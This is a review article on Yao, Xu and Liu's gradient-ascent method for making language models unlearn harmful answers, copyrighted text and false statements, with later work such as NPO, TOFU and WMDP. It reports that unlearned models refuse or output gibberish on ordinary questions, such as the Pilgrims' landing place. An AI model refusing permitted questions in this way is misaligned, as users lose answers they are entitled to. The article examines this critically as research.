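# Yao, Xu and Liu's gradient ascent method for making language models unlearn harmful data

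## The case for training on bad examples alone, and how the method works

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen data, or behaviour learned from it, no longer affects its output. Computer scientists first worked on it for classifiers, models that sort images or records into fixed categories. In October 2023, Yao, Xu and Liu of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, proposed it as a low-resource way to stop a language model from giving harmful answers. In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, they collected examples of what a model should not write and ran its training in reverse on them. They argued that the same procedure could erase copyrighted text and reduce false statements.

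Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Training uses real text and a loss that measures how badly the model predicted each token. Each token adds the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Gradient descent calculates how changing each of the model's weights would affect the loss, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. Gradient ascent moves the weights in the opposite direction, which makes the text less likely.

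A language model trained on internet text learns the harmful parts too. The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People write good answers, and the model trains on them. A second model then learns from human preferences how to score answers, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that score highly.

Unlearning has traditionally aimed to make a model behave, on any input, as it would if it had been retrained without the unwanted data. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026) call this the gold standard in *Loss is Not Behavior*. Retraining a language model is rarely practical because it takes so much computation. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) put the original training of Llama 2 7B, a fairly small model from Meta, at more than 184,000 hours of processor time.

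Yao and colleagues want the model's answers to certain prompts to differ as much as possible from known unwanted answers. These prompts and unwanted answers make up the forget set. The effect should carry over to similar prompts outside the set, answers to ordinary prompts should stay close to the original model's, and the method should take far less computation than retraining. They do not try to match a model retrained without the unwanted data, because without retraining there is no such model to compare with, and the training data is vast and often inaccessible. The forget set also need not come from the training data. It can represent a general concept such as harmfulness, in which case nobody can list the documents to delete.

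This standard is much looser than the classical definition because it specifies only what behavior to avoid, not a target to reach. A model that answers every harmful question with blank space fully satisfies the new standard, although a model retrained on ordinary text would be very unlikely to do that.

### The argument from limited resources

The method is for developers who cannot afford RLHF because they have little computing power and no budget to hire people to write good answers. Bad answers are inexpensive to collect. Users report them, and red teams (testers who try to provoke misbehaviour) find more. Software can do much of the collecting, since an uncorrected model readily produces bad answers. Training on them takes about as much computing power as light fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on a small dataset.

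Bad examples also allow a direct correction. Yao and colleagues imagine a user asking an uncorrected model how to hurt people most efficiently. The most likely next tokens are words like "Gun", "Poison" or "Fire". RLHF works indirectly, over many rounds, until harmless tokens become more likely than these. Gradient ascent lowers the harmful tokens' probabilities immediately. A developer with no good answers to train on can still move the model away from the bad ones, even without knowing which direction leads to a good one.

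Yao and colleagues also argue that undesirable answers often do more damage than desirable ones can make up for. Someone who asks a model hundreds of questions and gets one harmful reply may lose trust in it immediately, however good the other replies are. They therefore put stopping harm first, even if the model answers with nonsense. According to the notes to the released code, ByteDance's *LLM Unlearning* (2023), users should expect whitespace, special characters and nonsensical strings after harmful prompts.

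This is a good argument for a developer in that position, but it overstates how reliably gradient ascent leads away from harm. Yao and colleagues call this "almost guaranteed", but probability taken from one token has to go to others. Eldan and Russinovich give the example of a model that completes a sentence about Harry Potter's two best friends and puts nearly all its probability on "Ron" or "Hermione". If training lowers the probability of "Ron", "Hermione" takes its place. Similarly, lowering the probability of "Gun" could make "Poison" the most likely answer. A large and varied forget set reduces this problem because it lowers the probability of many harmful answers at once.

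The assumption that good answers are unavailable is also doubtful. A refusal is a good answer to a harmful question and takes one sentence to write. Yao and colleagues test a variant that trains the model to reply "I can't assist it."

### The update and its three losses

The method repeats one update many times:

θ ← θ − ε₁∇L_fgt − ε₂∇L_rdn − ε₃∇L_nor

Here θ stands for the model's weights, ∇L is the gradient of a loss L, and the numbers ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ set how much each loss counts. The first two losses build on the ordinary prediction loss for an answer y to a prompt x:

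L(x, y; θ) = −Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The sum includes only the answer's tokens. Yao and colleagues found this much more effective than including the prompt as well, plausibly because a harmful question is mostly ordinary words that the model still needs.

**The forget loss** is L_fgt = −Σ L(x_fgt, y_fgt; θ), summed over the forget set. Because of the minus sign, gradient descent on L_fgt is gradient ascent on the prediction loss.

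**The random mismatch loss**, L_rdn, trains the model by ordinary gradient descent to respond to each forget-set prompt with unrelated answers. It averages L(x_fgt, y_rdn; θ) over a pool of such answers for each prompt, then sums these averages over all forget-set prompts. ByteDance's code draws five answers at random from TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, and its pool includes both the dataset's correct and incorrect answers.

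**The normal loss**, L_nor, preserves the model's other behavior. It uses a set of harmless prompts and answers, and at each answer token it measures the KL divergence from the original model's prediction to the current model's. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another: KL(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q). Yao and colleagues use the original model as P, which makes this the "forward" version. The penalty is large when the current model gives very little probability to a continuation that the original gave noticeably more. Suppose the original gives two continuations probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the unlearned model gives them 0.999 and 0.001. The forward divergence is 0.37, while the reverse, which RLHF typically uses, is 0.10.

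In one experiment, Yao and colleagues used gradient ascent without random mismatch to make OPT-1.3B, an open model with 1.3 billion weights, unlearn harmful answers. They trained on 1,000 batches of two examples each, or at most 2,000 different bad answers. They set ε₁ to 0.5, ε₃ to 1 and the learning rate (the size of each step) to 2×10⁻⁵.

### Does random mismatch help?

Yao and colleagues give two reasons for adding random mismatch, which trains the model on irrelevant but grammatical answers. One is that a model can stop producing a bad answer either by forgetting it or by losing the ability to write coherent text, and training on grammatical answers should make the second outcome less likely.

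Their other reason is mathematical. Write g for the gradient of the loss on the bad answer, and g_rdn for the gradient of the loss on a random one. A small step of size λ along g raises the loss on the bad answer by about λ‖g‖², where ‖g‖ is the length of g. If g is very short, almost nothing happens. That is a real risk with memorised text, because the gradient shrinks as the model becomes more certain of a token. Adding random mismatch changes the step to λ(g − g_rdn), and the gain in loss becomes about

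λ‖g‖² − λ g·g_rdn

Suppose ‖g‖ = 0.01, and g_rdn has length 1 and points in exactly the opposite direction. The first term is 0.0001λ and the second adds 0.01λ, 100 times as much. But if g_rdn is perpendicular to g, the second term is zero, and if it points the same way as g, the second term is −0.01λ and the step makes the bad answer more likely. The appendix doesn't prove that g_rdn will point in a helpful direction. Yao, Xu and Liu only hope that a randomly chosen answer will sometimes make it do so.

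There is a better reason to think random mismatch could help, at least with the first token of the answer. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, so if the model is nearly certain of a bad first token, training it towards a different one has to take most of the needed probability from the bad one. If there were only two possible tokens, the gradients for learning them would point in exactly opposite directions. From the second token on, though, the two answers continue from different text, so this constraint no longer applies between them. Both answers are also in English, so part of each gradient improves the model's English, and that part works against the forgetting. Experiments are needed to show whether random mismatch does help.

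### Three observations behind the design

Yao and colleagues worked out much of the design through experiments on the language model OPT-1.3B, with harmful questions and answers from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset and TruthfulQA as the normal set.

Yao, Xu and Liu found that the model could keep giving harmful answers even when its loss on the harmful examples was high. After about 200 batches of gradient ascent, that loss had passed 60, but the model still produced a slur when asked for insults about someone's smelly hair. It took about 1,000 batches for the model to return nothing but whitespace. The researchers therefore recommend continuing for three to five times as many batches after the loss has risen sharply.

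How strange this result is depends on whether the loss of 60 is a total or a per-token average. The paper's formula adds up the loss over an answer, and a total of 60 over 30 tokens would be unremarkable. But ByteDance's code averages the loss per token, which would mean the model gave a typical token of the training answer a probability of about 10⁻²⁶. Even then, the result makes sense, because the loss measures only one particular wording and a harmful question has many harmful answers.

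Yao and colleagues say this differs from classifiers, where the loss is often a strong indicator of forgetting. Later work casts doubt on that contrast. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, then used several gradient-based methods to make them forget a class. Even when the loss on the forgotten data matched, the models could behave very differently from one another and from a retrained model.

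Anyone who follows the advice to keep training also needs a way to decide when to stop. The released script is meant to end the run once the loss on bad answers reaches 100, but it flips the sign of that loss before comparing it with the limit, so the limit never takes effect.

The second observation was that normal answers degrade easily. After about 1,000 batches of gradient ascent alone, the model also wrote nonsense in reply to harmless questions, such as a string of hash signs when asked whether one can marry a cousin in Australia. Ordinary training on the normal set did not prevent this well. Keeping the model close to its original predictions worked best, so L_nor does this using KL divergence. The damage is hard to reconcile with the paper's argument that large language models have enough capacity to tolerate a method as crude as gradient ascent. Researchers later disputed why the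 damage occurs and how far KL divergence limits it.

The third concerned format. If the forget set consists of questions and answers and the normal set of book text, the model can learn to write nonsense whenever the input looks like a question, without unlearning anything about harm. Yao and colleagues therefore match the formats of the two sets, pairing harmful questions with TruthfulQA and passages of *Harry Potter* with other books. Matching removes the easiest way to tell the sets apart, but the model may still find others. *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning* concludes that methods based on gradient ascent generally work by distinguishing the target data and suppressing the related output, which leaves open whether the knowledge is ever removed from the weights.

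### Precedents and priority

Yao and colleagues revised the paper in February 2024 and published it later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In the abstract, they describe the work as "among the first" on the subject. They make a stronger claim in the conference version, writing that before their work "there has not been any LLM unlearning benchmark data or method".

The claim to be first is wrong. A year before the first version of Yao, Xu and Liu's paper appeared, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) had applied gradient ascent to language models of up to 2.7 billion weights in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*. Their method negates the training loss on text that the model should forget. Jang and colleagues published the paper in July 2023 at ACL, a major language technology conference, and also claimed to be first. The NeurIPS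 version of Yao and colleagues' paper does not cite them, although it does cite Eldan and Russinovich, who discuss their work. A footnote in the revised preprint sets aside earlier work because it needed good examples, but Jang and colleagues used none in training.

Jang and colleagues wanted to protect privacy, so they targeted exact passages from the training data, typically 32 at a time. They also had a principled rule for when to stop, which counted a passage as forgotten once the model could reproduce it no better than it could, on average, reproduce text it had never seen. Yao and colleagues instead targeted a kind of behaviour, wanted the effect to extend to new prompts, and added the random mismatch and normal losses. They also argued for unlearning as a substitute for RLHF. These are real contributions, but Yao and colleagues were not the first to use gradient ascent on a language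 model. A later survey, *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (2025), correctly describes Jang and colleagues' method first and then Yao and colleagues' as another of the same type.

Eldan and Russinovich published their work in the same month as Yao, Xu and Liu's paper. They kept the classical aim, trying to imitate a model that had never been trained on the *Harry Potter* books. They considered reversing the loss but rejected it after poor results. One problem was that much of any book is ordinary language. If the text reads "Hello. My name is Harry", penalising the model for predicting "Harry" damages its ability to handle the phrase "my name is". Instead they trained the model towards generic substitutes, the words it might have predicted without training on the books. When asked who Harry Potter is, the resulting model described him as a British actor, writer and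 director.

Yao and colleagues object to this because they think no answer is better than a wrong one. They have a point for users who want facts, since a fluent false answer can mislead them in a way a blank one cannot. But a wrong guess doesn't fail the classical standard, because a model that had never seen the books might well guess too. Their use of random mismatch also weakens their objection, since it trains the model to write fluent sentences that may be false. In one of the paper's samples, OPT-1.3B responds to a question about whom to steal money from by stating that nothing in the universe is as massive as the solar system. This statement is false, though nobody would mistake it for an answer to the question.

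## What the paper's experiments found

Yao and colleagues tested the method on three open models, OPT-1.3B, OPT-2.7B and Llama 2 7B, and on three kinds of unwanted output: harmful answers, passages from a copyrighted book and false statements. The unwanted output fell sharply in almost every case, and the models mostly produced blank space or nonsense instead. The evidence that they still handled normal prompts as before is much weaker than the evidence for this drop.

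For each test, Yao, Xu and Liu compared the original model with three altered copies. The first, a baseline, was fine-tuned normally on BookCorpus, a collection of book text. The second unlearned by gradient ascent (GA) with the normal loss, and the third also used the random mismatch loss. The table gives the percentage of prompts that drew unwanted output. The first figure in each cell is for prompts from the forget set, and the second is for similar prompts the model had not unlearned.

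| Unwanted output | Model | Original | Fine-tuned on books | GA | GA + mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | OPT-1.3B | 47 / 53 | 34.5 / 34.5 | 1 / 3 | 6 / 7 |
| | OPT-2.7B | 52.5 / 52.5 | 15 / 16 | 1.5 / 4 | 3 / 4 |
| | Llama 2 7B | 54 / 51.5 | 51 / 52.5 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 3 |
| Copyrighted text | OPT-1.3B | 15 / 20 | 78 / 76 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| | OPT-2.7B | 74 / 70 | 80 / 71 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
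| | Llama 2 7B | 81 / 81 | 81 / 81 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| False answers | OPT-1.3B | 58.5 / 60 | 48 / 46 | 11 / 9 | 15 / 10.5 |
| | OPT-2.7B | 60 / 55 | 48 / 43.5 | 10.5 / 9 | 12.5 / 12.5 |
| | Llama 2 7B | 49.5 / 45.5 | 48 / 43.5 | 13 / 8.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 |

In 16 of the 18 unlearning runs, more than 80% of the text the model wrote in reply to these prompts was a single repeated character.

### Harmful answers

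The forget set came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset whose answers carry safety labels. Yao and colleagues tested each model on 200 prompts from the forget set, 200 unseen harmful prompts and 200 normal questions from TruthfulQA. On the forget-set prompts, Llama 2's rate of harmful answers fell from 54% to 2% with GA and 1% with random mismatch. On the unseen harmful prompts, it fell from 51.5% to 1% with GA and 3% with random mismatch. The results on unseen prompts matter most because users will rarely type the exact questions in the forget set.

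Fine-tuning on books left Llama 2's rate of harmful answers almost unchanged, so extra training alone doesn't explain the fall. It did cut OPT-2.7B's rate to 15%, but the printed samples suggest this was because the model had started to answer questions with garbled scraps of dialogue, and incoherent answers are less likely to be harmful.

The paper concludes that the models "indeed forget the concept of harmful behaviors", but some of the samples suggest that the unlearning was less selective. Not every prompt in the harmful test set is harmful, and one asks how to lower the risk of getting hit by lightning. The original Llama 2 gave sensible advice, such as not standing under a tall tree. After GA, the model wrote a meaningless string, and with random mismatch it wrote only blank space. A model that had forgotten only harm would still have answered. However, the GA model correctly explained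 "hot" and "cold" cognition, another harmless question, so it had not lost the ability to answer everything from PKU-SafeRLHF.

A moderation model, also trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, decided which answers were harmful. Yao, Xu and Liu consider this an advantage because the model should judge this kind of answer accurately. But if the dataset's labels miss some kind of harm, the unlearning and the moderation model will probably both miss it. This can't account for the main result, though, because a blank answer is harmless by any standard.

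With 200 prompts, the gap between 1% and 3% is only four answers, which could easily be chance. The researchers ran no statistical tests, citing the cost, but Llama 2's drop from 108 harmful answers to 4 is so large that a test is hardly necessary.

### Normal answers

To check that normal answers survived, Yao and colleagues used a reward model, the kind RLHF uses to score answers, and BLEURT, which scores how similar two texts are in meaning. For BLEURT, they took three answers from each model to the same question and kept the best match between the unlearned model and the original. The original Llama 2 scored −0.421 against itself, which isn't a perfect match because its answers vary from one try to the next. After it unlearned harmful answers, the score fell to −0.689 with GA and −1.319 with random mismatch, compared with −0.436 after fine-tuning on books. The paper describes the unlearned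 models' normal answers as close to the original's, which is hard to reconcile with the score of −1.319.

The reward scores, though better, are too noisy to show that a model's normal behaviour survived unlearning, and they barely change even when its replies break down completely. After OPT-1.3B unlearned false answers by GA, seven of its eight printed replies to normal questions were incoherent. Its reply about whether cage-free hens can go outdoors began "have most" and continued with a jumble of "the", "a" and "all". In the eighth reply, it refused to name the US president. Yet the average reward on normal questions fell only from −3.604 to −3.917. One likely reason is that the original model's answers were already poor. Asked whom Pocahontas married, it replied "Her father". In another run, the reward rose by 0.6 after unlearning, which the researchers attributed to chance.

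The test questions also favoured the method because they came from TruthfulQA, the same dataset that served as the normal set. ByteDance's code keeps a fifth of the questions for testing, but draws the random mismatch answers from the whole dataset, including the answers to the test questions. None of the experiments tested whether the models could still do arithmetic, summarise a document or write code.

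In the February 2024 preprint, Yao and colleagues reported that random mismatch preserved normal performance, because it raised the reward score of all three models in the harmfulness test. The NeurIPS version no longer lists this among its findings, but the claim remains on their conference slides. In the nine combinations of model and task, random mismatch gave a higher reward than GA alone in four and a higher similarity in six.

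The experiments leave open whether adding random mismatch improves on gradient ascent (GA) alone. Most comparisons of the two also changed another setting. For OPT-1.3B, for example, the learning rate was ten times higher with GA alone. Only two comparisons, both with Llama 2, kept the other settings equal. Random mismatch raised similarity and lowered the reward in the copyright test, but did the opposite in the test of false answers.

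### Passages from *Harry Potter*

For the copyright test, Yao and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* to make sure its training data included the book. They then made it unlearn part of the text. Each test prompt was a 200-character passage, and they compared the model's next 200 characters with the book's. They used 100 prompts from passages the model had unlearned, 100 from passages it had learned but not unlearned, and 100 from BookCorpus.

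Yao, Xu and Liu counted a completion as a leak if its BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share, was above a threshold. To set the threshold, they sampled 100,000 sentences from the book, averaged their BLEU scores and took 10% of the average. They don't say what they compared the sentences with. The book has far fewer than 100,000 sentences, so they may have compared random pairs. In that case, a completion would count as a leak if it overlapped with the book more than a tenth as much as two random sentences from the book do on average.

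Whatever the exact procedure, a completion needed little overlap with the book to count as a leak. After fine-tuning on BookCorpus, OPT-1.3B had a leak rate of 78%, even though the researchers call its *Harry Potter* completions "pure hallucinations". In one Llama 2 sample, the prompt breaks off as Dudley bawls "I don't want h", and the original model continues with "amburgers! I want pork chops!" In the book, Dudley is complaining about Harry. Llama 2's leak rate of 81% before unlearning therefore doesn't mean that it could recite 81% of the passages. The low threshold makes the result after unlearning more convincing, since a rate of 0% means that no completion overlapped with the book even slightly.

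According to a footnote, a completion also counts as a leak if more than 80% of it is one repeated character. Read literally, this contradicts the results, because the unlearned models mostly produced such completions and their leak rates would be close to 100%. The researchers presumably meant that such a completion does not count as a leak. Diversity, the share of an output's tokens that are distinct, was 0.007 for every unlearned model. In the preprint's raw samples, Llama 2 produced blanks or rows of dots, and OPT-1.3B after GA repeated "Harry" over and over.

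Normal completions deteriorated least in this test. Llama 2's reward fell from −4.657 to −4.664 with GA and −4.827 with random mismatch, and the printed continuations are fluent. But the two sets of text, though both from books, were easy to distinguish by format. The BookCorpus samples are all in lower case with spaces around the punctuation, while the *Harry Potter* passages have ordinary capitals and spacing. Yao, Xu and Liu did not test whether the unlearned models could still continue a novel by another author with ordinary capitals and spacing.

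### False answers

The third forget set came from HaluEval, which pairs questions with wrong answers. Yao and colleagues used 70% of the data for unlearning and 20% for testing. An answer counted as false if its similarity to the stored wrong answer was at least 10% higher than its similarity to the correct one. By this measure, Llama 2's rate of false answers fell from 49.5% to 13% with gradient ascent and 11.5% with random mismatch. On unseen questions, it fell from 45.5% to 8.5% with either method.

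The researchers explain that the model only has to learn which questions to answer. They describe HaluEval's questions as deliberately misleading and TruthfulQA's as straightforward, and they expect the model to learn the difference. They don't claim that unlearning one wrong fact corrects another, which would be surprising. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to stop answering one dataset's questions, including those it could have answered correctly. For example, after unlearning, OPT-2.7B gave no usable answer when asked whether Julia Alvarez and Raymond Queneau were novelists, which they were.

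TruthfulQA is also an odd choice of normal set, because many of its questions invite false answers. One is which common vaccines permanently modify your DNA. The original Llama 2 responded with a list of vaccines, and it still did so after unlearning harmful answers. The normal loss keeps the model close to its original predictions on such questions, whether or not they are true.

The remaining false answers, about 10%, are more likely a result of how they were measured than a sign that this task is harder than the other two, as Yao, Xu and Liu suggest. With random mismatch, Llama 2's diversity on these questions was below 0.01, so nearly all its output was one repeated character. Such an answer states nothing, but it can still score as slightly more similar to the wrong answer than to the right one. A new falsehood may also go uncounted if it doesn't resemble the stored one.

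### The comparison with RLHF

Yao and colleagues compared unlearning with RLHF only on OPT-1.3B and only for harmful answers. They ran the full RLHF procedure on PKU-SafeRLHF with mostly default settings. They also reported results for RLHF's first stage alone, supervised fine-tuning on good answers.

| Method | Harmful, seen prompts | Harmful, unseen prompts | Diversity, seen prompts | Reward, normal prompts | Similarity to original, normal prompts |
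|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 53% | 0.787 | −3.599 | −0.778 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34% | 38% | 0.801 | −2.916 | −0.639 |
| Full RLHF | 4% | 7.5% | 0.868 | −3.212 | −0.834 |
| GA | 1% | 3% | 0.118 | −3.838 | −1.034 |
| GA + mismatch | 6% | 7% | 0.832 | −2.982 | −0.943 |
| GA + fixed refusal | 1% | 3% | 0.864 | −3.257 | −1.077 |

Unlearning took about 2% of the time that full RLHF took on the same processor. The paper says that unlearning achieved "better alignment performance", but Yao and colleagues call the performance "comparable" on their slides for the same conference, as does ByteDance in its notes to the code.

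Calling the method "comparable" to RLHF is fair if we count only harmful answers. Over the 400 harmful prompts, the GA model gave 8 harmful answers, the RLHF model 23 and the random mismatch model 26. GA's lead is probably too large to come from the choice of prompts, although nobody knows how much a second training run would change it. But RLHF is meant to produce good answers, and the GA model mostly avoided harm by writing nothing useful. On normal questions, the RLHF model scored better than the GA model on both measures. The random mismatch model had a higher reward than the RLHF model, but it was no better at avoiding harm. So no version of the method beat RLHF at both avoiding harm and giving good answers.

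The researchers point out that RLHF had good answers to learn from and their method did not, which they consider a handicap. That's true, but the harmful rate doesn't measure what RLHF learns from those answers. Their method probably does take much less computing time than RLHF. The experiments didn't test whether it also takes less human work, because the forget set came from a dataset that already had safety labels.

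The most practical result, in the last row of the table, comes from the variant that trains on a fixed refusal instead of random answers. Its harmful rates matched GA's, and users would get a readable reply. Its diversity score of 0.864 is weak evidence that the replies vary, since a short sentence repeats few tokens even if the model gives it every time. Llama 2's diversity after GA was even higher, at 0.953, although many of the raw samples are long unbroken strings of "texttt", which may have counted as single words because they contain no spaces.

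For the NeurIPS version, the researchers ran the unlearned models' output through a nonsense detector and replaced whatever it flagged with "I can't assist it." The printed samples are full of that sentence, so readers could easily think that all the unlearned models refuse politely. The researchers disclose the replacement in the appendix and recommend it to developers who don't want users to see gibberish. The preprint shows the original blanks and strings.

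Yao and colleagues name one limitation in their conclusion, which is that the method may cause models to refuse normal prompts. The paper's sample outputs include several such refusals. When asked where the Pilgrims first landed, the original Llama 2 began its answer with Cape Cod, which is correct. After unlearning false answers, with or without random mismatch, it replied "I can't assist it." The paper gives no figure for how often this happens.

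## Whether gradient ascent ruins the model, and the repairs it prompted

Gradient ascent can do mild damage, such as making a model refuse a few normal questions, or it can leave the model unable to write anything coherent. Yao and colleagues saw this incoherence in their early experiments, but they expected the method to damage large language models less than small classifiers because the larger models have far more capacity.

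Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, traced the damage to the gradient ascent loss itself. When they ran gradient ascent alone on the chat version of Llama 2 7B, the model's utility (its performance on everything it was not meant to forget) soon fell to zero, and it wrote gibberish. They named this catastrophic collapse. Several later methods keep Yao and colleagues' design of one loss for forgetting and another for preserving normal behaviour, but replace the forgetting loss.

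### Why the push never fades

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If an unwanted token has logit z and probability p, its prediction loss is −log p, and

∂(−log p)/∂z = −(1 − p)

Ordinary training raises a token's logit z with a push proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. The push fades as the model learns, falling to 0.001 at p = 0.999. Gradient ascent applies the same push in the opposite direction, so it pushes hardest on tokens that the model already avoids. Its push grows from 0.4 at p = 0.6 to 0.999 at p = 0.001.

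Late steps of gradient ascent achieve little, since readers would not notice a token's probability falling from one in a thousand to one in a million. But each step changes weights that the model also uses for other text. These changes don't stop on their own, because the loss, −log p, can grow without limit.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, describe the same mechanism differently. The gradient of log p is ∇p/p, and they blame the division by p, which gives more and more weight to tokens the model has already unlearned. But ∇p also shrinks as p falls. For the token's own logit, ∇p is p(1 − p), so dividing by p leaves 1 − p.

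Zhang and colleagues proved a version of the argument for logistic regression, a simple model that classifies examples by a weighted sum of their features. They assumed that the examples to be forgotten overlap very little, and measured the model's distance from its starting point by how much its scores on those examples had changed. This distance grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under their own method, where each tenfold increase in steps eventually adds the same fixed amount. The theorem explains why gradient ascent keeps moving the model away from its starting point, but it doesn't prove that the model's other answers get worse, which is a finding from experiments.

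### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues' replacement, negative preference optimization (NPO), comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler alternative to RLHF. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate model to score them. Zhang and colleagues dropped the preferred answer from its formula. The result needs only bad answers, as Yao and colleagues' method does:

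L_NPO = (2/β) × the average of log(1 + (π/π_ref)^β)

Here π is the probability that the current model gives to a whole unwanted answer, π_ref is the probability that the original model gave it, and β controls how quickly the push fades. The loss can never fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient from gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

2π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β)

With β = 0.1, the weight is 1 at the start, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. Once the answer is 1,000 times less likely than it was, the weight is about 0.67. At 10⁻²⁰ of the original probability, it is about 0.02. Because π is the product of the probabilities of all the answer's tokens, a drop that large in a 30-token answer means only that a typical token is about a fifth as likely as before. As β approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

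### The test on invented authors

Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark that Maini and colleagues released in 2024. It contains 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors. Researchers train a model on all 200, then make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Because the authors are invented, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else. The dataset is also small enough that researchers can train a second copy without the forgotten authors and compare the two models, which Yao and colleagues could not do.

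Forget quality on TOFU is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with the retrained one. Zhang and colleagues counted forgetting as meaningful when this value was above 0.05, where the test can't reliably distinguish the two models. When 10% of the authors were to be forgotten, NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining data was the only method that exceeded this threshold and kept most of the model's utility. With suitable weights on the two losses, it also exceeded the threshold when forgetting 50% and 90% of the authors.

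Gradient ascent came close to the retrained model only briefly. In the 1% test, its forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then dropped sharply. In the larger tests, its forget quality never reached 0.05. Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when the peak came, which makes it hard for a developer to stop there.

Part of this failure depends on the classical definition of unlearning. Forget quality falls as gradient ascent continues because a model that outputs gibberish about an author doesn't behave like one that was never trained on text about him. Yao and colleagues would accept the gibberish but not the loss of utility, which their own standard also forbids. Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent in three forms: alone, combined with ordinary training on the remaining data, and combined with a KL divergence penalty. They didn't include random mismatch, so they did not test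 the full method.

NPO also depends on the second loss. Raising that loss's weight from 0 to 2 improved forgetting as well as utility, which surprised Zhang and colleagues. They suggest that the second loss preserves the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. The optimiser may also contribute to the improvement. They used AdamW, which rescales each step according to the recent size of the gradients, so the steps do not necessarily get smaller as NPO's gradient shrinks. A second loss, if present, then determines more of each step.

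### Does a larger model tolerate more?

Wang and colleagues ran gradient ascent on Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion weights) and Llama 2 7B. They added a KL divergence penalty every time. They also tried NPO and their own method, weighted gradient ascent (WGA), which multiplies each token's share of the loss by p^α, where p is the probability the model gives the token. With α = 5, a token at p = 0.6 gets a weight of 0.08 and a token at p = 0.1 gets 0.00001, so a token has little effect on training once the model has forgotten it. The table gives each model's utility after forgetting 1%, 5% and 10% of TOFU.

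| Method | Phi-1.5 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.38 / 0 / 0 | 0.54 / 0 / 0 |
| NPO | 0.48 / 0.38 / 0.39 | 0.62 / 0.53 / 0.51 |
| WGA | 0.52 / 0.51 / 0.52 | 0.65 / 0.64 / 0.62 |

In the 1% test, the larger model lost 15% of its utility and the smaller one, Phi-1.5, lost 27%. This gives the capacity argument some support, although Phi-1.5 also had twice the learning rate. With 5% or 10% to forget, both models collapsed completely, so greater capacity may have delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. The larger forget sets also meant more training, about 60 steps for 5% compared with roughly a dozen for 1%.

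Wang and colleagues compared two gradients at each step, one for forgetting and one for the loss on all other data, to see where the damage came from. Steps that made Llama 2 forget the chosen authors damaged its other answers by a similar or greater amount. The damage was greatest in the early layers, which they associate with general knowledge. But when they limited how far the forgetting went, even plain gradient ascent could do more good than harm. This conflicts with Yao and colleagues' advice to continue unlearning long after the loss has risen sharply.

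Wang and colleagues confirmed Yao and colleagues' choice of KL divergence for preserving normal behaviour. It had the strongest effect of three methods used alongside NPO, but it wasn't strong enough to stop gradient ascent from ruining the model in the larger tests.

NPO did more damage than its utility scores suggest. Wang and colleagues also measured how much Llama 2 retained of the answers about the remaining authors. In the 10% test, this score fell from 0.83 to 0.13 with NPO, but only to 0.66 with WGA. However, WGA's answers were less like the retrained model's, and no method brought Llama 2 near a forget quality of 0.05 in either the 5% or the 10% test. Zhang and colleagues' result for NPO may have been better partly because they plotted each method at the point in training where its forget quality peaked.

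Results for the full method, which later papers call LLMU, are uneven. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) includes it in two comparisons. In one, which concerns *Harry Potter* and uses figures from an earlier paper, LLMU's added losses clearly prevented a collapse. The measure was perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Gradient ascent alone raised OPT-2.7B's perplexity from 15.6 to about 10⁷¹, while LLMU left it at 15.8. Llama 2 7B's perplexity rose from 9.0 to 47.3 with gradient ascent alone and to 9.1 with LLMU.

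In the other comparison, the models had to forget 1% of TOFU. LLMU barely reduced the utility of Llama 2 or Phi-1.5, but it cut OPT-2.7B's utility from 0.51 to 0.18. Gradient ascent alone left OPT-2.7B at 0.49, so in this case LLMU's additions to gradient ascent made the loss of utility worse.

### The test on hazardous knowledge

LLMU did worst in a test by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions about knowledge of biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that could help someone cause mass harm. Li and colleagues tried to remove the biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, an open chat model. They measured its remaining general abilities with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and MT-Bench, on which GPT-4 grades conversations. Random guessing scores 25% on WMDP and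 MMLU.

| Test | Original | LLMU | SCRUB | SSD | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 63.7% | 59.5% | 43.8% | 50.2% | 31.2% |
| Hazardous cybersecurity | 44.0% | 39.5% | 39.3% | 35.0% | 28.2% |
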